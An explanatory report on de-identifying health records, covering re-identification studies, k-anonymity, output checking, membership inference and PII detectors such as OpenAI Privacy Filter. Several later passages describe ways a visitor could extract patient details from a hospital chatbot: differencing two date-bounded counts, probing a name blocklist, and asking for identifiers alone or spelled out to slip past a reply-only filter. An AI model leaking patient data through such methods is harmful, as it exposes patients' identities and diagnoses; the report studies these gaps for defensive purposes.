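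Narayanan assumed an attacker who knows a patient's sex and age band, seven diagnosis codes with the year of each, and roughly how many codes the patient has. He calculated that this information would single out about half of the patients with seven or more codes, even in a population of 10 million. A quarter of patients had that many codes, so about 12.5% of all patients were vulnerable. The estimate is rough because he extended a straight line far beyond the data.

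Narayanan's figure also measures something different from El Emam's 0.84%. It is the share of patients who would be unique to a very well-informed attacker, while El Emam's is how often a less informed attacker succeeds against a random member. Narayanan calls deriving probabilities from such assumptions "largely meaningless", and offers his own figure mainly to show how much a mild change in the assumptions can alter the result. He also concedes that someone who already knows a patient's diagnoses would learn little more from the file.

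The file replaced doctors' identities with codes but still showed which patients each doctor had treated. By grouping codes that shared patients, Narayanan found 180 clusters, most of which looked like hospitals. At least four seemed to specialize in children. A public list of hospitals affiliated with Heritage had only one whose name suggested a children's hospital, the Children's Hospital of Orange County, and he was confident that it was one of the four. Most clusters had only a few hundred patients, so an attacker who knows where someone was treated needs to know far fewer of their diagnoses to find their record.

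El Emam and colleagues answered Narayanan only in part. They cite his work as an analysis of a prerelease version of the data. Narayanan says he received the data too late to influence the release. They also report removing a doctor's code wherever they estimated that fewer than 20 doctors shared the same pattern of specialty, workplace, procedure and diagnosis. For timelines, the simulation tested only what a neighbor would gain from knowing the order of one pair of values per field.

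The two sides also disagreed about the State Inpatient Database. El Emam and colleagues bought California's file and estimated that an attacker could correctly match at most about 1.7% of the contest records to it. Narayanan thought most patients would be straightforward to match. They may have differed because his argument depends on the intervals between claims, which their estimate did not use. Neither side attempted a match. A match would have added the patient's race, month of birth and exact diagnoses to the contest record, but not a name.

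Narayanan still thought that large-scale re-identification of patients was unlikely, because too few people wrote about their medical care online. San Francisco General Hospital saw about 50,000 patients a year but had 117 reviews on Yelp. He suggested that the organizers search the web for each patient by name before the release and remove anyone who had posted about their health. The organizers would then measure some of the auxiliary information instead of guessing at it, though he expected the approach to become impractical as more people shared such details.

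### k-anonymity and the edX students

The edX team relied on k-anonymity. For example, another team using this method to publish a table of five students might replace birth years with decades and, where necessary, countries with continents, while leaving the course results unchanged.

| Row | Birth year | Published as | Country | Published as | Statistics course | Law course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
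| 1 | 1984 | 1980s | Italy | Italy | Certificate | Dropped out |
| 2 | 1987 | 1980s | Italy | Italy | Dropped out | Not enrolled |
| 3 | 1992 | 1990s | Kenya | Africa | Certificate | Not enrolled |
| 4 | 1995 | 1990s | Ghana | Africa | Certificate | Certificate |
| 5 | 1995 | 1990s | Ghana | Africa | Dropped out | Certificate |

The published rows form a group of two and a group of three. k is the size of the smaller group, so the table is 2-anonymous for birth year and country. An employer who knows that an applicant is Italian and was born in 1984 can't tell row 1 from row 2. But if the applicant's résumé lists a certificate in statistics, only row 1 fits, and the employer learns that the applicant dropped out of the law course.

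In *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, Cohen (2022) carried out this attack on the real data. Harvard and MIT had published records of 476,532 edX students with k set to 5. These were education records, covered by the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), so nobody made a HIPAA determination. The US Department of Education advised that groups should have at least three people, and perhaps five or ten.

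Cohen chose the edX dataset to answer a standard defense of de-identification. In their 2011 review of attacks, El Emam and colleagues had argued that we learn little about de-identification from a successful attack if nobody had defensibly de-identified the data. That defense doesn't apply to edX, because Harvard professors of computer science and statistics oversaw the work, lawyers for both universities guided it, and the team documented its methods and found a "low probability" of re-identification. Cohen says the process arguably met HIPAA's expert standard too, except that HIPAA requires a "very small" risk rather than a "low" one.

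The team had protected 17 combinations of fields separately. For each of 16 courses, it grouped students by gender, birth year, country, enrollment in that course and number of forum posts there. It also grouped them by the full set of courses they took. It did not consider all of these fields together, and 33,925 students, or 7.1%, were unique when they were combined. Some of these cases are ambiguous because many students had not reported their gender or birth year, but 9,125 were unique even after Cohen allowed for every possible missing answer. The published file also fell short of the team's own standard, since 245 students had a set of courses that nobody else shared. Cohen suspects that the team deleted rows for other reasons after forming the groups.

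None of the 17 combinations included certificates, even though edX was working with LinkedIn at the time to let students display them on their profiles. Cohen paid $119.95 for a month's LinkedIn subscription, searched for 135 students with distinctive records and found three. All three had failed to complete a course. He was 90–95% confident in the matches but could not confirm them, because his university's ethics board told him not to contact the students. After he reported the first match, Harvard and MIT promptly replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted one.

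Three of the 135 searches succeeded, a rate of 2.2% among students Cohen had picked because they stood out. A group size of five implies a limit of 20%, so the release did well on average. But k-anonymity is supposed to protect every student, and for those three the probability was above 90%. The mistake resembles the gaps in Safe Harbor, because a k-anonymous release also depends on a list. The experts had to list the fields an attacker might know, and they left out certificates.

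Cohen proved that even putting every field on the list does not always fix this. Most k-anonymity software coarsens data in fixed steps, such as from year to decade, and a good program coarsens no more than it has to. In the table above, a reader who sees two Italians from the 1980s can therefore infer that they were born in different years, because otherwise the program would have kept the year. The inference is stronger for a yes-or-no field, because if the program blanks it in a matching pair of records, one must be a yes and the other a no.

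Cohen proved that for some datasets with many fields, an attacker can use such inferences to recover a large share of the hidden values with near certainty. The attacker needs no outside information about the people in the data. The attack works against any program that coarsens along a ladder and never more than necessary, even one that treats every field as identifying. However, Cohen constructed the data and the ladders for the proof and did not test the attack on real software. As far as he knows, none of the free packages he lists guarantees to coarsen as little as possible. The theorem refutes the general claim that k-anonymity is safe once the list of fields is complete, but how often a real release would fail this way is still unknown.

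### What an expert can keep

A hospital that follows a list has to delete listed details even when they are harmless. Malin, Benitez and Masys (2011) showed in *Never Too Old for Anonymity* that hospitals could release exact ages over 89, which Safe Harbor forbids, at no more risk than a Safe Harbor release if they made other fields coarser. In a made-up example, an area of 25,000 people has five women aged 93, so a record that gives one woman's area and exact age could describe any of five people. If the hospital gives only her state, with 6 million people, the record could describe any of about 1,200. A researcher who studies aging would gladly accept a less precise location in return for exact ages, but Safe Harbor doesn't allow that exchange.

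Dates are another example. Researchers often need to know how many days passed between two events, and a hospital can preserve these intervals by shifting all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days. Malin (2016), in *Prepared Statement of Bradley Malin, Ph.D*, told a federal advisory committee that it was unclear whether Safe Harbor permits this. An expert can assess the risk and decide whether to allow it.

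### Whether experts agree

Malin, who had helped draft HHS's guidance as a paid consultant, told the committee that it was not clear about what "risk" means. Experts used at least three measures. "Marketer risk" is the average risk over all records in a file. "Prosecutor risk" is the risk to the most exposed record when the attacker knows that the target is in the file, and "journalist risk" is the same measure when the attacker doesn't know. Heritage's 5% limit was on journalist risk. In the 20% sample described above, the same file would have a prosecutor risk of 25%, and an expert who preferred that measure would have rejected it.

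Malin also noted that an expert may put a time limit on a determination, but nothing indicates whether it should be a day or five years. It is unclear whether the expert should consider only the intended recipient or also a thief who hacks the recipient's computer. Malin asked for more standardization and transparency, but he thought the system was generally working well because there was little evidence that anyone was re-identifying patients and harming them. That lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds because so few determinations are open to inspection.

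The committee was the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS), which advises HHS. According to NCVHS slides (2016), organizations used the expert method less often than Safe Harbor because it cost more and there weren't enough experts. The committee followed up with *Recommendations on De-identification of Protected Health Information under HIPAA* (2017), a letter urging the health secretary to improve current practice. HHS still requires no degree or certification for experts and sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

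As a result, whether a record passes can depend on which expert a hospital hires. Suppose 12 people share the details in a patient's record, so an attacker has a one in 12 chance (8.3%) of picking the right person. The record would pass the Medicare agency's 10% limit and the 20% limit implied by edX's groups of five, but fail Heritage's 5% limit. The regulation allows a hospital that finds one expert too strict to ask another, and doesn't require either analysis to be made public.

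Current practice is not much easier to check. *Semaglutide use linked to lower COVID-19 and influenza severity*, a study of hospital records held on the company nference's platform, describes how the records changed under an expert determination. The process removed names and precise locations, and replaced patient and record numbers with scrambled codes that nobody can reverse without secret values. The researchers state that the terms of the determination bar them from sharing the underlying records. That restriction lowers the risk by keeping attackers away from the data, but it also prevents people like Cohen and Narayanan from checking how well the records are protected.

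California's health agency, CalHHS, has tried to make judgments more uniform. The December 2025 edition of its guidelines, CalHHS (2025), includes a template for expert determinations and a justification of its thresholds. For tables of statistics, staff add up points. In CalHHS's *Assessing Potential Risk*, age bands wider than ten years score 2 points, and bands of one or two years score 7. Under CalHHS's *Assess Potential Risk*, the agency can release a table that scores 12 or less without further masking. Above 12, staff must mask more of the data or document why the dataset is less risky than its score suggests. Two analysts should get the same total for the same table. But the total is not the probability that someone will identify a person, and the agency chose the weights in advance, much as regulators chose the Safe Harbor list.

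An official limit from HHS would remove only part of the disagreement. If the limit had been 5% for everyone in 2011, El Emam and Narayanan could still have argued about whether the Heritage file met it, because they disagreed about what a neighbor knows. HHS would also have to specify what the attacker knows, including how many diagnoses the neighbor remembers and whether the neighbor knows the patient is in the file. Experts would then agree more often, but would have less freedom to protect a patient whose neighbors know more than HHS assumed.

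## Checking what leaves a secure research environment

A hospital or statistics agency can keep a dataset on its own computers and let researchers analyze it there instead of releasing it. In the UK, such a system is usually called a trusted research environment. Approved researchers log in remotely and work with detailed records that lack names, but they can't copy anything out. When they want to publish a table, graph or statistical model, a staff member called an output checker examines it first. Output checkers have done this work for decades, and checking a chatbot's replies is a similar task.

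### A minimum count as a rule or as a starting point

The most common rule in output checking is a minimum count, such as requiring every cell in a table to describe at least ten people. It resembles k-anonymity, but applies to a result instead of a dataset. Ritchie (2023) notes in *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* that three is the only minimum with a clear statistical justification. In a group of two, either person can subtract their own value from the total and learn the other's. Most organizations choose five or ten to leave a margin for error.

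The minimum is a hard limit in a *rules-based* regime and a starting point in a *principles-based* one, where a trained checker can make exceptions. Researchers may request an exception if the output exposes nobody, the detail matters to their work, and they seldom make such requests. The checker can also refuse a table that meets the minimum, for example because the patients would be easy to recognize.

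Ritchie favors the principles-based regime because strict rules can block safe outputs and pass unsafe ones. If a study reports that none of its patients over 80 had a living parent, the count of zero fails the rule, but nobody learns anything from it. A table showing that all 200 students in a survey had taken cannabis would easily pass, although it causes attribute disclosure. Averages can also disclose information about one person. If a Premier League footballer lives in a small village, the village's average earnings mostly reflect his pay, even if enough people live there to pass the rule.

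An organization can write another rule for each of these problems, but the list grows and the rules may contradict one another. It also has to choose a single minimum that is high enough to protect people and low enough to allow useful research. In a principles-based regime, the minimum can be high because a researcher with a good case can ask for an exception.

*Quantitative Data*, a guide on a website for output checkers, says that rules give consistent results over time and across teams, which appeals to statistics agencies. Rules also suit services such as Norway's microdata.no, where researchers submit commands and a computer returns the results. Staff need less training to apply rules, and researchers can predict what will pass.

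Judgment is less predictable, since two checkers may disagree. Disagreement seems to have been rare at the UK Office for National Statistics, which developed the principles-based regime in its Virtual Microdata Laboratory. In one case, five checkers independently reviewed a researcher's output and all gave the same opinion. Staff believed they refused about 5% of requests, but they kept no figures. This evidence is limited and comes from supporters of the regime.

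In Ritchie's version of judgment, the checker starts by assuming that there is no risk, then looks for a specific, plausible chain of events that would expose someone. The checker doesn't estimate a probability, because Ritchie considers statistical models of re-identification risk generally meaningless, since they can't represent what an attacker knows. Narayanan said much the same of the Heritage figures. In one of Ritchie's examples, a graph of wages by age shows a 19-year-old who earned about £70 an hour in 2002. This person might be an actor or a footballer, but Ritchie would release the graph because it is very unlikely that anyone would work out who it is.

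This is much faster than ruling out every imaginable attack, but it depends on the checker thinking of the plausible ones. The edX team didn't anticipate that students would post their certificates on LinkedIn. A checker who missed the same possibility would have found no plausible chain of events and approved the release.

### Two safe tables that expose one patient

Suppose an environment requires at least ten people per cell, and two research teams study admissions at the same small hospital. One team counts admissions through March 31 and the other through March 30.

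| Period | Alcohol-related | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 to March 31 | 24 | 61 | 85 |
| January 1 to March 30 | 23 | 61 | 84 |

Both tables pass, but subtracting the second from the first leaves one patient, admitted on March 31 for an alcohol-related condition. A neighbor who saw the ambulance that day can work out from the tables why the patient was admitted.

Output checkers call this *differencing*, and it works on averages too. In Ritchie's example, the mean earnings of 16 villagers are £49,125, and a researcher who leaves out the highest earner gets a mean of £32,400 for the other 15. The missing person's earnings are

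16 × £49,125 − 15 × £32,400 = £300,000.

A checker who looks at one output at a time will miss this, because neither table contains the patient's diagnosis. Ritchie says some organizations set their minimum at five or ten partly to protect against differencing, but the two hospital tables would pass even a minimum of 20. Hiding small cells doesn't help either, since neither table has any.

Rounding works better. If the hospital rounded to the nearest ten, both alcohol-related counts would become 20. But if the true counts had been 25 and 24, they would have become 30 and 20, and the neighbor could still have worked out the diagnosis. The hospital could also add a little random noise to each count. If the system draws new noise each time, someone can request the same table repeatedly and average the noise away. Some agencies prevent this by giving each record a fixed random number and calculating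 a cell's noise from the numbers of the records in it, so the same group of patients always produces the same answer.

Without such measures, the checker would have to compare every new table with all the earlier ones. At its peak, the Virtual Microdata Laboratory handled about 2,500 requests a year, which would mean comparing 3.1 million pairs. Even then, the checker would miss a matching table from another organization that holds the same records.

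Researchers usually produce such pairs by accident, but a chatbot's visitor can do so on purpose in a few seconds. If the hospital's website assistant could count admissions and had a rule against giving any number below ten, it would still answer one question about admissions through March 30 and another about admissions through March 31. A log of each visitor's questions might catch this, but two visitors could ask one question each, or one visitor could use two accounts. The hospital would have to track what the assistant had told everyone, or blur every count it gives.

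### When the output is a trained model

Researchers also want to take out models they have trained on patient records, such as a program that predicts who will survive a hospital stay. A checker who looks through a model and sees nothing wrong has little evidence that it is safe to release. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that environments relied on manual checks that were probably unfit for checking models.

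Some models contain their training records. A "nearest neighbors" model makes a prediction by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so its file has to include their records. Other models leak information less directly, and the usual test for this is *membership inference*, an attempt to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Membership itself can be sensitive. If a model predicts the outcome of cancer treatment, knowing that someone's record was in its training data reveals that they had cancer.

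The attack is possible because models tend to be more confident about records they trained on. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes a standard method, which Shokri and colleagues introduced in 2017. The attacker trains several "shadow models" on data they control, so they know which records each one used. They then train a classifier to distinguish those records from others based on the shadow models' confidence, and apply it to the real model's answers. Small hospital datasets are especially vulnerable because a model can *overfit* them, learning the quirks of individual patients instead of general patterns.

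Suppose an overfitted model is right about 95% of its training patients and 70% of other people. An attacker who guesses that a person was in the training data whenever the model is right about them will find 95% of the training patients, but will also wrongly flag 70% of everyone else. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains that this is why researchers measure how many people in the training data an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few others.

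A better attack might find only 10% of members but wrongly flag just 0.1% of other people. If it is run on 100,000 people, of whom 200 were in the training data, it will flag about 20 members and 100 others, so most of the people it flags will not be members. But an attacker who already thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbor took part can be 99% sure after a positive result. As with the Safe Harbor attacks, a leak that poses little risk to the average person can pose a large risk to someone the attacker already suspects of taking part.

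Researchers disagree about how much membership inference matters in practice. Smith, Albashir and colleagues, in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, cite two 2023 papers that found claims about such attacks to be frequently and vastly overstated. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that if the training data cover only a sample of the population, a person can plausibly deny that a matching record is theirs. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) adds that an attacker must already know a good deal about the person, and it treats a successful inference as a serious risk only if those details would single out one individual. These arguments are reassuring about a model trained on a small sample of a national population, but much less so about one trained on every patient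 at a clinic for a rare disease such as stiff person syndrome, especially if a patient could be identified by an unusual former job.

### What the UK projects recommend and test

In 2022 a UK project called GRAIMATTER published recommendations for releasing models. It had found no data breach caused by a trained model, so its advice was precautionary. Before a project starts, staff should set aside some records that the researchers never see. Once the model is ready, staff should run simulated attacks and compare how it behaves on the training records and the set-aside records. They should also read the code and check that the model's file is much smaller than the training data. They should not rely on average results, which can hide a high risk to a few patients. If a model fails, researchers can retrain it, or staff can keep it on a server and limit who uses it and how many queries they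 make.

A follow-up project, SACRO, developed software for these checks. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes the part for models, SACRO-ML, which warns researchers about risky settings before training. A decision tree, for example, sorts patients into groups called leaves, and the usual software allows a leaf with only one patient. This is the same problem as a table cell with a count of one, and it has the same solution, a minimum count set by the environment.

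After training, SACRO-ML runs simulated attacks on the model. One test gives the attacker the model's outputs for the real training and test records, which is more than an actual attacker would normally have. The test is deliberately pessimistic because staff can't control what new attacks people use once a model is public.

Another test checks for *attribute inference*, in which an attacker knows most of a person's record and uses the model to fill in a missing value. The program removes one value, such as blood pressure, tries every possible replacement and finds which one makes the model most confident. Any good medical model will help someone guess the blood pressure of patients outside its training data, so the test measures only how much more often the attack succeeds on training patients. If the attack works on 12% of training records and 8% of test records, the ratio of the two rates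 is 1.5, and anything above 1 counts as a leak.

Even with the software, a person still has to decide how much leakage is acceptable. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework of 28 recommendations covering a project from design to release. The framework sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how sensitive the leaked data would be. An earlier poster on the framework, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), groups models by the kind of output they produce, so staff don't have to analyze each new algorithm from scratch.

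Environments follow very different policies. Under the Eastern England Secure Data Environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026), checkers use SACRO-ML's results to decide whether to release a model, ask for changes or refuse it. A pilot there had already tested the SACRO tools and exported outputs from AI models, according to DARE UK's *Early Adopters*. UK LLC, an environment for data from long-running population studies, doesn't allow any AI model to leave "under any circumstances", although its May 2026 policy says that it will probably relax its restrictions on AI. A ban is the strictest possible rule list. It is reasonable for an organization that doesn't trust the tests yet, but it also blocks models that would expose nobody.

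### Whether people can check at a chatbot's speed

The Virtual Microdata Laboratory received about ten requests per working day, and one person usually cleared them in half an hour, or three minutes each. At that rate, a chatbot that sends 10,000 replies a day would need 500 hours a day of checking.

Software can do much of the checking. Alves and Ritchie treat output checking as an operational process, and Ritchie's guide uses their approach to divide requests into three types. About 90% are routine and could pass automatically, 9% need some human judgment and 1% are new kinds of statistics that need an expert. SACRO's software for tables follows this division of labor. It flags cells that break a rule, lets the researcher justify an exception and leaves the decision to a checker. When Grampian Data Safe Haven in Scotland tried it on past projects, it found problems as accurately as a human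 checker.

If software could also clear 90% of a chatbot's replies, people would need only 50 hours a day to check the rest, or about six full-time staff. But the 90% figure comes from statistics, which fall into a small number of types. Ritchie sorts them into 14 groups and says that once an expert has assessed a new type, it should never count as new again. Sentences about patients are harder to sort. Deciding that "retired lighthouse keeper" is too revealing doesn't settle whether "retired ferry captain" is, because the answer depends on how many ferry captains live nearby and who is asking.

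Output checking also depends on researchers' cooperation. They are trained, have a reputation with the staff, and can lose their access. Ritchie's guide assumes that they may make mistakes but aren't trying to expose anyone. A hospital can't assume that about anonymous visitors to its website, and it has no time to negotiate with them over a reply.

A hospital could still use human judgment before and after the conversation. Experts could attack the model before launch, as they do in research environments, and staff could review a sample of replies each day and adjust the automatic check. During the conversation, the assistant could withhold any reply that the software can't clear. This would block some harmless answers and would not help when the software wrongly clears a reply. If a reviewer finds the sentence about the lighthouse keeper the next morning, they can stop the assistant from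 repeating it, but the visitor will already have read it.

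## OpenAI Privacy Filter and other detectors of listed categories

The software that checks a chatbot's replies usually searches for listed types of *personally identifiable information* (PII), such as names and phone numbers, and blocks or masks what it finds.

### Patterns, checksums, dictionaries and taggers

The simplest detector is a *regular expression*, a pattern that describes the format of a piece of text. For example, `\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}` matches three digits, two digits and four digits separated by hyphens, the standard format of a US social security number. It also matches a part number in the same format, and it misses a social security number written with spaces.

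A *checksum* can rule out some lookalikes, because many official numbers contain a digit calculated from the others. Canadian social insurance numbers use the Luhn algorithm. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. In 123-456-782, the doubled digits become 7, 3, 8 and 4, which add up to 22. The other digits add up to 18, so the total is 40 and the number passes. The sample number in AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, 123-456-789, gives 47 and fails. Only one in ten random nine-digit numbers passes, so the check removes about 90% of false matches.

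Names have no fixed format, so some detectors look up each word in a dictionary of first names, surnames and places. But many names are also ordinary words ("May" could be a patient or a month), so these lookups lower *precision*, the share of a detector's findings that are correct. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, added a dictionary of US Census names and places to a detector for nursing notes. Recall rose from 96.3% to 96.7%, but precision fell from 71.7% to 51.7%.

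A *trained tagger* is a model trained on text in which people marked names, dates and other identifiers. It uses the surrounding words, so it can usually distinguish a patient called May from the month. It may do badly on text that differs from its training examples.

Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines several of these techniques. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, it runs a set of "recognizers" that each look for one or more types of PII and return a position and a score. Nearby words can help identify PII, such as "phone" before a string of digits. Presidio detects credit card numbers with a pattern and a checksum, and names with a trained tagger. Thoughtworks (2026), a consultancy whose teams use Presidio with language models, warns that it "isn't foolproof".

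Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists nationality, religion and political group, but not diagnosis or occupation. If the hospital ran Presidio on the reply about the lighthouse keeper, it would leave his job and disease but would probably mask "New England", since the location category includes regions.

### Filters on a chatbot's output

Cloud companies sell detectors like these as part of their chatbot services. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, places its filter between the customer's application and the model and checks both the user's prompts and the model's replies. The filter uses a trained model to detect 31 built-in types of PII, and customers can add their own regular expressions. For each type, the customer can block the whole reply, replace the item with a label such as {NAME}, or just record the finding.

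Microsoft says its equivalent can either flag personal data in a reply or block it. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes Google's version, which also screens prompts and replies. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* reports that the basic setting covers only credit cards, two kinds of US government number, financial account numbers and two kinds of Google Cloud credential, so a hospital that relied on it would let patients' names through.

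These filters don't cover every way information can get out. Many assistants can use tools to send messages or write files, and AWS notes that its filter doesn't mask an email address that the model passes to such a tool. The original prompts also stay unmasked in the AWS customer's logs. A hospital could therefore mask a patient's details in the on-screen conversation but still leave them in a file that nobody checked.

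### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late 2024, users who asked ChatGPT "Who is David Mayer?" saw it stop partway through the answer, erase the text and show an error message, according to reports in the AI Incident Database. The names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect (Willison, 2024). The cause was a hard-coded filter on ChatGPT's output. 404 Media found that typing a listed name anywhere in a prompt triggered the error.

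OpenAI had a reason to worry about at least two of the names. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley, a law professor, according to TechSpot. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. It soon fixed the problem for that name, but the other names still stopped the chatbot, according to the Deccan Herald.

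The filter was very good at finding the names. TechSpot reports that users couldn't get around it even by typing a name backwards and asking ChatGPT to reverse it. The problem was the policy of blocking every mention of a name, which affected the many people called David Mayer and blocked true statements about Turley along with false ones.

Users also worked out what was on the list by trying names until one failed. If a hospital's assistant refused to write patients' names but wrote everyone else's, a visitor could find out whether a neighbor was a patient by typing in the neighbor's name.

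### How OpenAI Privacy Filter labels text

On April 22, 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a trained tagger that anyone can download and run on a laptop. It tags eight categories: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It has no category for diagnoses, occupations or employers.

According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), Privacy Filter began as a small language model that predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word). OpenAI replaced the part that predicts tokens with one that labels them, then trained the model on examples of PII. To label a token, Privacy Filter uses up to 128 tokens on each side, whereas an ordinary language model uses only the preceding text. It labels the whole text in one pass.

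Privacy Filter gives each token one label. A label for PII identifies the category and whether the token begins an item, continues it, ends it or is the whole item. Eight categories and four positions make 32 labels, and one more label is for tokens that aren't PII. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", "Ben" begins a name and "Morgan" ends it.

The most likely label for each token, taken separately, can produce nonsense. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the model gives "Ben" a 60% chance of beginning a name, a 30% chance of being a whole name and a 10% chance of not being PII. It gives "Morgan" a 50% chance of not being PII and a 45% chance of ending a name. Choosing the top label for each would begin a name that never ends. Privacy Filter instead compares sequences that make sense:

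| "Ben" | "Morgan" | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Begins a name | Ends a name | 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27 |
| Whole name | Not PII | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 |
| Not PII | Not PII | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 |

The filter selects the first sequence, so it masks both words. This step is called span decoding, and users can adjust it. A hospital that worries more about leaks can favor labels that start or continue an item, which raises recall but also masks more harmless text.

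Users can't change the categories this way. To add diagnoses as a category, a hospital would have to train the model further on its own labeled examples. OpenAI did something similar internally, with a version that separates private addresses from public ones such as an official state residence.

Even with fixed categories, it can be hard to say what belongs in each one. The date category is supposed to cover dates that identify a private person. But in the sample email that OpenAI published with the release, the filter masks the date of a product launch, which doesn't seem to identify anyone.

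### How accurate it is

In OpenAI's headline result, the filter found 98.1% of the PII tokens in a corrected version of PII-Masking-300k, a large set of artificial texts in several languages. OpenAI corrected the data because the original labels were missing many items. It used another of its models to review items that the filter had found but the labels didn't include, and that model classified about 10,000 of them as PII. Human reviewers checked 100 of those classifications and agreed with all of them. This review could only improve the filter's score, because it didn't look for items that both the filter and the original labels had missed.

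The other results are much more mixed:

| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmark, corrected | 98.1% | 96.8% |
| Medical and legal questions, as released | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| The same, after training on 10% of that data | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| PII with no clue to what it is | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| PII with a clue just before it | 86.3% | 95.1% |
| PII with a clue just after it | 70.5% | 86.9% |

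The medical and legal questions are also artificial. The filter's precision on them was 41.4%, so more than half of the tokens it flagged were counted as false alarms. Many of these were names it had recognized correctly, but the dataset counts only details about the person asking the question, so flagging the name of anyone else they mention is scored as a mistake. Further training taught the filter to follow this narrower policy and to recognize the dataset's unusual account numbers.

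The clue tests used short texts such as "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571", and then the number alone. Recall for phone numbers was 91.9% with the clue and 31.8% without it. The clue made little difference for email addresses, because their format identifies them. Recall for street addresses was low in both cases, at 41.4% with the clue and 21.4% without it.

This matters for a chatbot because the clue may be in the question. If a visitor asks for a patient's phone number and tells the assistant to reply with nothing else, a filter that checks only the reply receives just a string of digits. The hospital could run the filter on the question and reply together. But in another OpenAI test, where the text introduced a code word for an account number and gave the number later, recall fell as the distance between the two grew.

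A visitor could also ask for the data in a different format. When OpenAI spelled out digits as words, the filter found 67.4% of the PII, and unusual spacing reduced recall to 63.1%. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee" and recommends human review for medical, legal and other sensitive uses.

### From one identifier to a whole document

Even 98% recall leaves a lot of documents exposed. Suppose a document contains 20 identifiers and the filter has a 98% chance of catching each one. If its errors are independent, the chance that it catches all 20 is

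0.98^20 ≈ 0.67.

So about one document in three would still contain at least one identifier. For a 99% chance of catching all 20, the filter would need 99.95% recall. Burkin's test set of hospital discharge summaries had about 59 identifiers per document, and a filter with 98% recall would catch every identifier in only 30% of such documents.

A chatbot's replies are shorter. A reply with two identifiers has a 96% chance of having both removed. But if the chatbot sends 10,000 replies a day and 100 of them contain one identifier, two identifiers will get through on an average day.

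Real errors aren't independent. A filter that doesn't recognize an unusual surname will probably miss it every time it appears, so more documents come out clean than the formula predicts, but the rest may contain the same missed name many times. The 98% figure also applies to tokens, and a long identifier is fully masked only if the filter catches all of its tokens. Recall also gives a missed birth year the same weight as a missed full name, although the name does far more to identify someone.

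### Tests on hospital notes

A detector's accuracy depends heavily on where the text comes from, as tests on clinical notes show. *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes* (Moore, Ranisau and colleagues, 2023) compared six detectors on notes from several hospitals. On nursing notes from a Boston hospital, a trained tagger found 39% of the names, while two tools based on rules and dictionaries found 97%.

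This result is weaker evidence for dictionaries than it looks, because the developers of one dictionary tool had used those same notes and the developers of the other had used notes from the same hospital. A third dictionary tool, Philter, found only 68%. On radiology reports from a children's hospital in Toronto, the tagger found 14% of the names and no tool found more than 57%. On one set of discharge summaries, the tagger found 63%, more than any of the dictionary tools.

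Burkin tested Privacy Filter with its default settings on about half of the Boston nursing notes. Privacy Filter found 33% of the identifiers, compared with 97% for deid, the rule-based tool whose developers had used the notes. On discharge summaries whose real identifiers had been replaced with invented ones, Privacy Filter found 29% and deid 92%. Some of the gap is probably because Burkin counted everything on the Safe Harbor list, including treatment dates, whereas Privacy Filter is supposed to flag only dates that identify a private person. Still, a hospital that used Privacy Filter without further training would leave most of the identifiers Burkin counted in place.

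Taggers can also miss an entire category they weren't trained on. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) tested two taggers trained on radiology reports that had no labels for locations. The taggers found none of the locations in a more varied set of notes from Stanford. Four large language models instructed to look for locations found at most 66% of them.

Human annotators miss identifiers too. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Language models flagged another 414, which the scoring software counted as false alarms. An expert reviewed 49 of these and confirmed that all were real identifiers. They included hospital abbreviations such as "TCH", names of buildings and codes for operating rooms.

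The team then corrected the answer key for the ten notes with the most disagreement, adding identifiers that the annotators had overlooked. Recall on those notes, with basic instructions that listed only the HIPAA categories, fell from 97% to 85% when measured against the new key. The drop would be smaller in a typical sample because these ten notes were unusually bad, but it shows that an incomplete answer key can inflate recall.

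A longer list fixed much of the problem. On the full set of notes, one model had missed 61 identifiers specific to the hospital. The model caught 48 of them when the team named those kinds of identifier in the instructions. Palacios and colleagues conclude that the model could recognize the identifiers but hadn't been told to look for them.

### What lists do well

A simple list is hard to beat for identifiers with a standard format. In the Houston notes, regular expressions found only 57.4% of all identifiers, but 96.4% of the items they flagged were real identifiers. A tool that combined rules with a tagger found every medical record number but fewer than half of the phone numbers, partly because the notes contained pager codes and internal extensions, which don't look like ordinary phone numbers.

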